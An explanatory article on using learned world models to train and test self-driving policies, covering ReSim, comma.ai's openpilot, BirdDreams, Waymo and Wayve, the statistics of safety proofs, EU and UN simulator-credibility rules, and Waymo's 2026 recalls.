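### Adding CARLA's failures to real footage

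ReSim is a world model trained on both real and simulated driving. Its training data include 4 million clips from driving videos on the internet, 85,000 from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA, each about five seconds long. In roughly half of the CARLA clips, the rule-based expert PDM-Lite drives normally. In the rest, PDM-Lite drives for one second, then another program takes over for four. That program may steer off course, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and hold full throttle behind another vehicle. Clips with these takeovers make up only about 1% of all the clips.

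Yang and colleagues started from CogVideoX, a network that generates video from text, and first trained it to continue the internet footage. They then added the car's future path as an input, given as eight points over four seconds. They hid the path for half of the NAVSIM clips so that ReSim could also learn to predict without one. They never hid it for the CARLA clips, because seeing a sudden swerve without the path could teach the model that cars swerve for no reason.

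Another addition is a loss for motion. The ordinary video loss compares each predicted frame with the real one. The new term compares the changes between frames:

motion error = [(dᵢ₊ⱼ − dᵢ) − (xᵢ₊ⱼ − xᵢ)]² ÷ s

Here x is the real video in compressed form, d is the prediction, i is a frame and j is a gap of one to four frames. Dividing by s keeps the error at a similar size for each gap. Suppose a car's real positions are 10, 12 and 14 metres. One prediction gives 11, 13 and 15, and another gives 11, 11 and 15. Every position is off by 1 metre in both, so the ordinary loss is the same. The motion error between neighbouring frames, before dividing by s, is 0 for the first prediction and 8 for the second, in which the car stops and then jumps.

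The researchers used 540 scenes from Waymo's public dataset, which ReSim was not trained on, to test whether the model follows a given path. Another network estimated the car's path from each generated video, and they measured how far this estimate was from the requested path.

| Video | Path error |
|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 1.18 |
| ReSim with CARLA clips | 0.86 |
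| Real footage | 0.58 |

The error of 0.58 on real footage comes from the measuring network. The CARLA clips reduced the error above that level by a little over half, from 0.60 to 0.28. This is a fairer measure of the clips' value than ReSim's lead over Vista, because Vista has a different design and different training data.

But the paths in this test all came from recorded human driving, so the figures don't measure how well ReSim simulates dangerous actions. The version without CARLA clips also lacked PDM-Lite's safe driving, which may account for some of the gain. For dangerous paths, 15 people answered 40 questions each, choosing between videos from Vista and the two versions of ReSim. The full version received the most votes for both realism and following the path. This is useful evidence, but viewers can't tell whether a real car would have stopped a metre earlier, and the study did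 not compare the videos with real crashes.

### A reward from CARLA

A policy test also needs a score for each video. Yang and colleagues trained a network called Video2Reward on 35,000 of their CARLA clips to predict CARLA's infraction score, which falls with collisions and other faults. It uses DINOv2, a frozen pretrained image encoder. Because DINOv2 produces similar features for real and simulated cars, the network's reward predictions can carry over to realistic video.

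ReSim generates a video for each of two plans, and Video2Reward scores the videos to choose between the plans. The ReSim paper reports a test of this method on 300 NAVSIM scenes in which only one of two planners, TransFuser and LTF, had succeeded.

| Method | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always TransFuser | 47.7 |
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Vista's reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
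| ReSim with CARLA clips | 74.1 |
| Always the better plan | 94.2 |

Always choosing the worse plan would score 47.7 + 47.2 − 94.2 = 0.7, so ReSim's 74.1 corresponds to choosing the better plan about 79% of the time, compared with 74% without the CARLA clips and 63% for Vista. The gain from the clips is about 14 scenes out of 300, and some of it could be chance. The benefit in everyday driving would be much smaller, because the researchers picked scenes where the planners disagreed.

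ReSim can also drive. When it isn't given a path, it generates video of a likely future, and another network estimates the car's path from that video. This method scored 86.6 on NAVSIM, compared with 84.6 for LAW. A network of the same design that received only past images scored 78.4. With real future footage in place of the generated video, the method scored 90.8.

In ordinary sim-to-real transfer, a policy learns in CARLA and then has to work on real images. ReSim reverses this by using real footage for the streets and normal traffic, and CARLA for the failures missing from that footage. This is a sensible division, because CARLA can stage any number of crashes, while its images are among its weakest features. But it means ReSim learns what happens in a crash from CARLA's physics, and how other drivers respond to a reckless car from CARLA's scripts. Its reward also keeps CARLA's scoring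 of how bad each fault is.

ReSim takes two minutes to generate four seconds of video on one data-centre processor, so it can't compare plans in a moving car. It also generates only a front view, which rules out testing planners like UniAD that need several cameras. Yang and colleagues showed a simple policy driving inside ReSim, but left training policies in it and comparing them fairly to later work.

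### A learned simulator behind a commercial product

The company comma.ai did train a policy inside a world model, and then put it in customers' cars. Its openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software for ordinary production cars, and the driver has to supervise it. As *Learning to Drive from a World Model* explains, the training data were 400,000 one-minute recordings of driving. The world model predicts the next image from

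p(xₜ ∣ past images and positions, next position, future images and positions)

The last input is one second of real footage from later in the same recording, starting at most seven seconds after the model's context ends. If the policy drifts half a metre to the left, this footage shows where the human driver ended up, so the model can predict a path that leads back there. The policy then learns to copy the first action on that path. The model thus supplies the corrections that a human demonstrator provides in DAgger.

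Giving the simulator future footage from the recording also limits what it can represent. In one example, the generated traffic light turns green to match the later footage. Every recording that ends safely biases its simulation towards the same safe ending. If the policy brakes too late behind another car, the model might make that car move off instead of showing a collision. This bias matters less for copying good steering than it would for estimating how often the policy crashes.

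A formula separate from the world model converts the policy's commands into the car's next position, adding random steering delays, wind and other disturbances. Developers can therefore vary the car's response without retraining the world model.

The researchers compared this simulator with an older method, reprojection, which uses estimated distances to redraw a real image from a slightly different position. Reprojection assumes the scene is static, so a neighbouring driver can't react, and it usually works only within about 4 metres of the recorded position. The redrawn image also has flaws that grow with the size of the shift. A policy can learn to infer its own error from these flaws, which don't exist on the road. To discourage this, the researchers restricted the vision network's output to about 700 bits.

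They tested three policies in MetaDrive and on 1,500 recordings that they had kept out of training.

| Training | Returned to its lane position | Completed lane change | Error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Reprojected images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that matched the recordings most closely drove worst, as expected from covariate shift. The other two drove about equally well, so the experiment supports training in a simulator but gives no evidence that the world model was better than reprojection. The world model also didn't fully reproduce commanded movements. When the researchers commanded a half-metre sideways shift, the generated car moved less than that.

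For about two months, 500 users drove on real roads with the two simulator-trained policies. They kept openpilot engaged for 52.5% of the distance with the world-model policy and 48.1% with the reprojection policy. This suggests that drivers found both useful, but engagement doesn't measure safety. The policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control handled the speed.

### What openpilot uses now

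The product adopted the research in stages. *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, was the first version trained with a world model providing the correct actions, but its images still came from reprojection. *openpilot 0.10.3* changed the simulated disturbances so that training could switch to generated video, which it did with version 0.11 in March 2026. Version 0.11.2 followed in October.

*openpilot 0.11* gives speed control as a main reason for the change. Reprojection could simulate only small changes in speed, so earlier policies got little practice at reaching a suitable motorway speed. The new world model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of video. It generates 12.2 frames a second on one processor, and the policy uses five frames for each second of driving, so practice runs at about 2.4 times the speed of real driving. An added technique called classifier-free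 guidance makes the model follow commanded movements more closely.

The company's description of this as the first robotics product trained fully in a learned simulation is slightly too strong, because only the smaller network that chooses actions is trained in the simulator. The network that processes the camera images is trained separately. The company also argues that a policy smaller than its simulator won't exploit the simulator's flaws. A larger simulator may have fewer flaws, but size alone can't prevent a policy from exploiting them, because even a small network can learn a simple false cue.

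In September 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). These crashes are evidence about training in a world model only if a policy trained that way was controlling the speed. But openpilot can also leave the speed to conventional cruise control, and many of its versions predate the learned simulator.

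### Traffic that reacts to the car

Many learned simulators replay the recorded movements of other vehicles, so those vehicles can't react when the policy does something the human driver didn't. The first version of NAVSIM has the same limitation.

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST that predicts the other vehicles' movements itself. From a single camera image, it generates a realistic front view and a simple bird's-eye view together, using two networks that exchange information at every layer. The front view includes details such as traffic lights, while the bird's-eye view shows positions and distances without one vehicle hiding another.

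The bird's-eye view also makes the car's path easier to follow. It covers 69.3 metres with 480 pixels, so driving 5 metres forward shifts the picture by about 35 pixels. The software shifts and rotates the latest view along the chosen path to show how the scene would look if all other road users stood still. The model then has to add their movements.

When BirdDreams was given recorded paths from NVIDIA's dataset, the car in its videos was on average 3.83 metres from the requested position. The error was 5.88 metres for a version of OmniDreams, the NVIDIA model that BirdDreams builds on, and 9.65 metres for Vista. Some of this error may come from estimating positions from video. But an error of nearly 4 metres is more than the width of a typical lane and far too large for testing whether a car can squeeze past a van.

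To judge the reactions, Seo and colleagues gave BirdDreams and OmniDreams the same road map and the same unusual paths for the car. They showed 25 people pairs of the resulting videos. Viewers found BirdDreams's traffic more realistic in 57% of 375 comparisons and OmniDreams's in 24%. They complained of a missing reaction, such as a driver who failed to brake, in 11% of comparisons for BirdDreams and 19% for OmniDreams.

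A viewer can judge whether one reaction looks natural, but not how often real drivers would react that way. If every driver in a simulator braked politely, each video might look natural, but the simulated traffic would still be much safer than real traffic.

BirdDreams can produce different reactions to the same action. In one example, the same starting image and path led to a crash with one random seed and no crash with another. This is realistic, since drivers differ, but it means that estimating a policy's crash rate takes many runs. Measuring a 10% crash rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.02² = 225 runs. Those runs precisely estimate the crash rate in the model, which may differ from the rate on a real street.

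### What Waymo and Wayve claim

The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's path, the layout of the scene and the behaviour of other road users, or request changes such as snow or nightfall in words. They can also rerun a real drive to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

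Waymo argues that Genie's training on a huge variety of videos lets the model simulate things Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Its examples show that the model can draw such scenes, but Waymo gives no figures for how accurately the model follows a path, predicts other drivers or reproduces the results of road tests. A model that draws a realistic elephant may still be wrong about how drivers behave near one.

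Wayve has developed its GAIA series since 2023. *GAIA-2* (2025) generates views from all around the car and lets engineers set the car's speed, the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. According to EVMagz, GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and learned from ten times more data. Wayve says its simulated tests mirror results on the road (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). That is the right thing to measure, but supporting the claim would take matched simulated and road results for several driving policies, including some that drive badly. Wayve has a validation project with Warwick called DriveSafeSim. According to Seo and colleagues, GAIA-4 (August 2026) starts from recorded scenes and can add vehicles that react to the car while the rest of the scene follows the recording.

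### The circularity problem

Suppose that in all of a company's recordings, oncoming drivers slow down when a car pulls out. A policy trained in a world model built from these recordings can learn to rely on other drivers slowing down. If the company tests the policy in another model built from the same recordings, the oncoming cars will probably slow down there too. The policy would then pass the test, even though it would fail with a driver who speeds up.

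Developers can detect ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, by setting some recordings aside for testing. That doesn't reveal this problem, because the impatient driver is missing from both the training and test recordings.

The risk is greatest when the policy and the simulator also share a network. NVIDIA's OmniDreams generates video and can also learn to predict the path the car should take. Seo and colleagues adapted BirdDreams in the same way. They tested this version on recordings not used in its training, where the best of its six predicted paths was on average 0.295 metres from the driver's path, compared with 0.318 for OmniDreams. If they had tested it inside BirdDreams, much of the same network would have generated both the traffic and the response to it.

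Real recordings are still a useful check on the simulator. Developers can give it the path that a human driver took and compare its prediction with what followed. The check is stronger with data from another company, as in ReSim's test on Waymo's dataset, because the cameras, roads and drivers differ. But a recording shows only what followed the driver's actual choice, so it can't directly check predictions for other actions. Developers could partly overcome this limit by removing one type of event, such as drivers who refuse to yield, from all the training data. They could then compare the simulator's predictions with the removed recordings to see how badly it handles that kind of gap.

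Another approach is to test the policy in a simulator built independently of the world model. comma.ai's world-model policy passed 43 of 44 tests in MetaDrive, whose graphics and physics are not based on the company's recordings. This is good evidence that the policy didn't depend on flaws in the generated video. The tests covered only lane keeping and lane changes, so they are much weaker evidence of how well the policy handles other drivers. Charraut and colleagues and KE:SAI also tested their policies on several benchmarks, which makes it easier to notice when a good result depends on a single simulator.

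The value of a second simulator depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two simulators each miss 20% of a policy's dangerous errors. Only 4% of the errors escape both if their misses are independent, but 20% still escape if both miss the same ones. In that case, the second simulator increases confidence without catching any more errors. Hand-built and learned simulators probably share fewer mistakes than two models trained on the same recordings, but they can still share an assumption, such as that drivers usually brake to avoid a crash.

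Developers can also broaden the training data, as ReSim does with driving failures simulated in CARLA and Waymo does with the general video used to train Genie. Broader data is less likely to omit an event entirely, but this approach can create new shared gaps if many companies build their policies and simulators on the same few pretrained video models.

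## What simulated tests can show about road safety

Developers use simulators to find faults and to argue that a car is safe enough for public roads. Arguing that a car is safe enough is much harder than finding faults, because deaths are rare even when humans drive.

### How many miles a proof takes

About 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the federal road-safety regulator. Suppose a company wants to show that its car does no worse. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is

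P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rN)

If a car averages r fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving N miles without one falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/N. Lowering that limit to 1.10 per 100 million miles requires about 273 million miles without a fatal crash. Matching the 2024 rate would require 252 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million.

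One fatal crash during the test raises the required distance from 273 million miles to 431 million, and a second raises it to 572 million. A car as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving 273 million miles without a fatal crash, and even a car five times safer would have only a 55% chance.

These figures treat each death as a separate crash, although some crashes kill several people. The national rate also covers every kind of road and driver, including drunk drivers. A robotaxi that drives only in cities needs to be compared with human driving on the same streets.

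Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same proof takes fewer miles. For an injury 50 times as common as a death, 5.5 million miles would be enough. But a car with a low injury rate in slow city traffic could still have a fault that kills people on motorways.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts Waymo's driverless fleet at 4,488 cars. If each drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would cover 273 million miles in about 13 months. The software would change several times in that period. An update can introduce a new fault, and miles driven with earlier software are weak evidence about such a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, for example, covers only Waymo software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November. One car with this software slowed for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted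 its stop arm.

### What simulated miles add

Simulated miles take little time to produce. OpenGigaflow runs 10 million steps a second, so it can simulate 273 million miles in about eight hours, if each step covers a tenth of a second of driving at 15 metres per second.

The company can't simply use those miles as N, though. Some of the car's fatal mistakes will also happen in the simulator and others won't, so

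real rate = rate from mistakes the simulator reproduces + rate from mistakes it misses

Simulated driving measures only the deaths caused by mistakes the simulator reproduces. Suppose a car's real rate is 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and the simulator reproduces the mistakes that cause 0.3 of those deaths. Ten billion simulated miles would produce about 30 deaths, so the car would seem almost four times safer than the average human driver when it is really more dangerous. More simulated miles would only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

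Simulated results can also be too pessimistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite evidence that only some of the failures found in simulation recur on physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give conflicting results for the same driver-assistance system.

Simulation is more useful for answering a narrower question, such as how often the car crashes when another driver cuts in. Developers can then combine the answer with real data:

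death rate = Σ (events per mile) × (chance of a crash in the event) × (chance that the crash kills)

Suppose recordings show one dangerous cut-in every 10,000 miles. The car crashes in 10 of 100,000 simulated cut-ins, and crash records suggest that one such crash in 100 is fatal. Cut-ins then cause 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles. Meeting 100,000 cut-ins on real roads would have taken a billion miles. But if real drivers cut in more abruptly than simulated ones and the true chance of a crash is 50 times higher, cut-ins cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, almost half the average for all human driving.

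### The safety argument and its premises

An argument from simulated tests to safety on the road needs four premises:

1. The test scenarios cover what the car will meet.
2. The simulator reproduces what matters in each scenario.
3. The software passes.
4. The company will notice when the road differs from the tests.

Engineers can only write scenarios for events they have thought of, so the first premise is never strictly true, and Fail2Drive showed that new situations can matter a lot. A defender can reply that the list can be incomplete as long as the missing events are rare or mild enough. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles without meeting any type of event missing from the list. By the 3/N rule, such events happen at most 30 times per 100 million miles. If one in 100 would be fatal, they add at most 0.3 deaths over the same distance. That death estimate is unreliable, though, because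 nobody knows how deadly an event is before anyone has seen it. The company can also keep the car off roads it hasn't tested.

Real data are plentiful for ordinary driving but scarce for crashes, where the simulator's accuracy matters most, so developers have little to check it against. Test tracks help because a real car can brake for a dummy pedestrian without hurting anyone. If the simulator reproduces 18 of 20 failures staged on a track, it seems to catch 90% of them, but at 95% confidence it could still miss up to 28% of such failures. A track also can't show how an ordinary driver reacts when a robotaxi pulls out.

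Passing a simulated test is weaker evidence of safety if developers kept changing the software until it passed. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. If a company tries 20 unsafe versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers can guard against this by holding back some scenarios for a final test. They need new scenarios for each final test, because they learn what to fix when the software fails one.

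The fourth premise can make up for weaknesses in the others. If a company catches a fault early, it matters less that the tests missed it. Many faults cause harmless incidents before they cause a death. If a fault leads to 100 near misses for every death, and the company takes the cars off the road after the third near miss, the chance that someone has already died is about 3%. For faults that rarely give a warning, the first sign may still be a death. The company also has to repair the fault properly once it catches it.

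### What regulators ask for

The European Union accepts simulated tests as evidence for approving fully automated vehicles, but manufacturers must first show that the simulator is credible. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which is in force and available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out how. It names five properties to assess:

- capability, or what the simulator can do and the risks of using it
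- accuracy, or how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, or the training and experience it requires
- fitness for purpose, or how well it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions

The manufacturer documents the simulator's assumptions, checks its code for errors and varies the inputs to find which affect the results most. It then compares simulated with real results, such as positions, speeds and when the car brakes. It can validate the sensors, the car and the surroundings separately or test the whole system. Finally, it estimates the uncertainty in the results and adds safety margins where necessary.

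Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will stop 1.2 metres from a pedestrian. Track tests show that its errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. For 95% confidence, a manufacturer could subtract 1.645 × 0.4 = 0.66 metres and count the gap as 0.54 metres. A predicted gap of 0.6 metres would count as a failure, because it is smaller than the 0.66 metres subtracted.

The approval authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests. It then permits use of the simulator within stated limits. This part of the regulation does not set a numerical threshold for how closely simulation must match reality, so the manufacturer chooses one and has to justify it.

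The rules define a model broadly enough to include a world model, but some requirements would be hard for one to meet. A simulator with random outcomes must be able to repeat a run exactly, which a video model can do if it stores its random seed. The regulation also requires showing that the simulator will perform "in the same manner" in scenarios not covered by the validation. This is much harder, because a learned model's accuracy on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that it simulates crashes accurately.

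After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and show every year that the car's record is consistent with the safety assessment made before its launch. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type under the small-series scheme. This amendment prepares for the limit to be lifted for automated valet parking at up to 30 kilometres per hour, and leaves the credibility rules unchanged.

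The United Nations (2026) circulated a wider set of rules, draft Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, on 30 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules cover both systems that let the driver stop watching the road and fully driverless ones. Manufacturers would have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average death rate, which includes careless drivers. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, proving that a system is as safe as they are through road driving alone would take about 545 million miles.

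According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on a safety case, audited safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests. A safety case is a structured argument with evidence, much like the four premises above. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes how the companion global draft applies its credibility requirements to track and road tests as well as simulation. That makes sense, because a track test with a foam pedestrian is also a model of the real event.

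### Waymo's 2026 recalls

Waymo tests its software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and its cars still had trouble with familiar hazards in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and four days later it decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. When the report was submitted on 6 May, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

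Closed construction zones caused a longer series of failures, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) sets out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
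| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 systems |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the original version of this filing, was submitted on 17 June. In both versions, the possible reasons for the failures are that the software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June update addressed both possible causes and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

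Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state also cited a car that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and no cars collided. It then paused freeway driving in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

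On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Rivers reports that they cover all 4,488 driverless cars. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites another report that gives a figure of 3,871, the same as in June.

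Floods and roadworks are well-known hazards, so these events are good evidence that testing can miss dangerous responses even to familiar conditions. They also count against the fourth premise, because similar failures happened again after each repair, even though Waymo noticed the problem within days each time. By the 3/N rule, showing that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed zones takes 3,000 closures without a failure. Simulation can supply that many layouts quickly, but they are useful only if they reproduce whatever caused the car to fail.

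The recalls don't show that a world model was at fault. The spring filings leave the cause field blank and don't mention world models or simulation, so they don't show whether Waymo had simulated these situations beforehand or whether the cars had passed. An article on world models and roadworks by the Chinese outlet 具身研习社, *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), also warns against blaming the world model. It says that missing a sign is closer to a perception failure, while ranking hazards wrongly is closer to a planning failure. It recommends turning each incident into many simulated variants, with different speeds, cones and nearby traffic, and checking that the repair hasn't made the car worse at something else.

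The 3,871 recalled systems are those with the affected software. Far fewer cars entered a construction zone, so the recalls also don't measure how deadly the cars are.

### Monitoring and falling back

Roads and traffic change after a car goes on sale or into service, a process called drift. Software can detect drift by looking for unfamiliar inputs, either by comparing the features of a new image with those of its training images or by checking whether the members of an ensemble disagree. This would probably not have helped at the flooded road, because the car had already detected the water but had no rule to stop.

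A world model offers another check, because engineers can compare its predictions with what happened next. Suppose the model predicts that oncoming drivers will brake in 90% of encounters. Over 400 encounters, about 360 drivers should brake, with a standard deviation of 6. If only 330 do, the shortfall is five standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. A single car with 20 encounters could not reliably detect the same difference, so companies need to pool data across the fleet.

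Some predictions will look too optimistic even without drift, because a planner tends to choose plans that its model overrates. Engineers therefore have to compare the current error with the error at launch. This check also can't find a safe plan that the model wrongly rejected, because the car never carried it out.

When a monitor raises an alarm during a drive, the car can slow down, request help from a remote operator or stop somewhere safe. Regulators call this stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. If a car fails to reach one when it needs to, EU rules require the manufacturer to report the failure within a month.

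Public evidence on how well these monitors work comes mostly from simulators, and it is mixed. Ensemble disagreement gave useful warning of crashes in CARLA, but SAFER's risk predictor missed most of the collisions that its own planner caused. The predictor raised no false alarms in 4,500 uneventful decisions, but by the 3/N rule, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 1,500 if the decisions were independent. At ten decisions a second, that would be one false alarm every two and a half minutes.

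Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because real dangers are rare. Suppose a car meets a dangerous unfamiliar situation once every 10,000 miles, and its monitor checks for one every second. At 30 miles per hour, the monitor makes 1.2 million checks for each real danger. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, it raises 12 false alarms for every real danger. A fleet of 4,488 cars driving 150 miles a day would make about 800 needless stops daily.

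Needless stops can hurt people. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles because they braked hard unnecessarily, sometimes causing collisions and injuries, according to 具身研习社. Waiting for several alarms in a row would prevent many such stops, but a car at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres during a three-second wait. It can slow down gently while it waits, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false and shortens the stopping distance if it is real. Similarly, under the EU's valet-parking rules, a car that only seems to have left its approved area because of a brief positioning error may carry on once it has confirmed its location.
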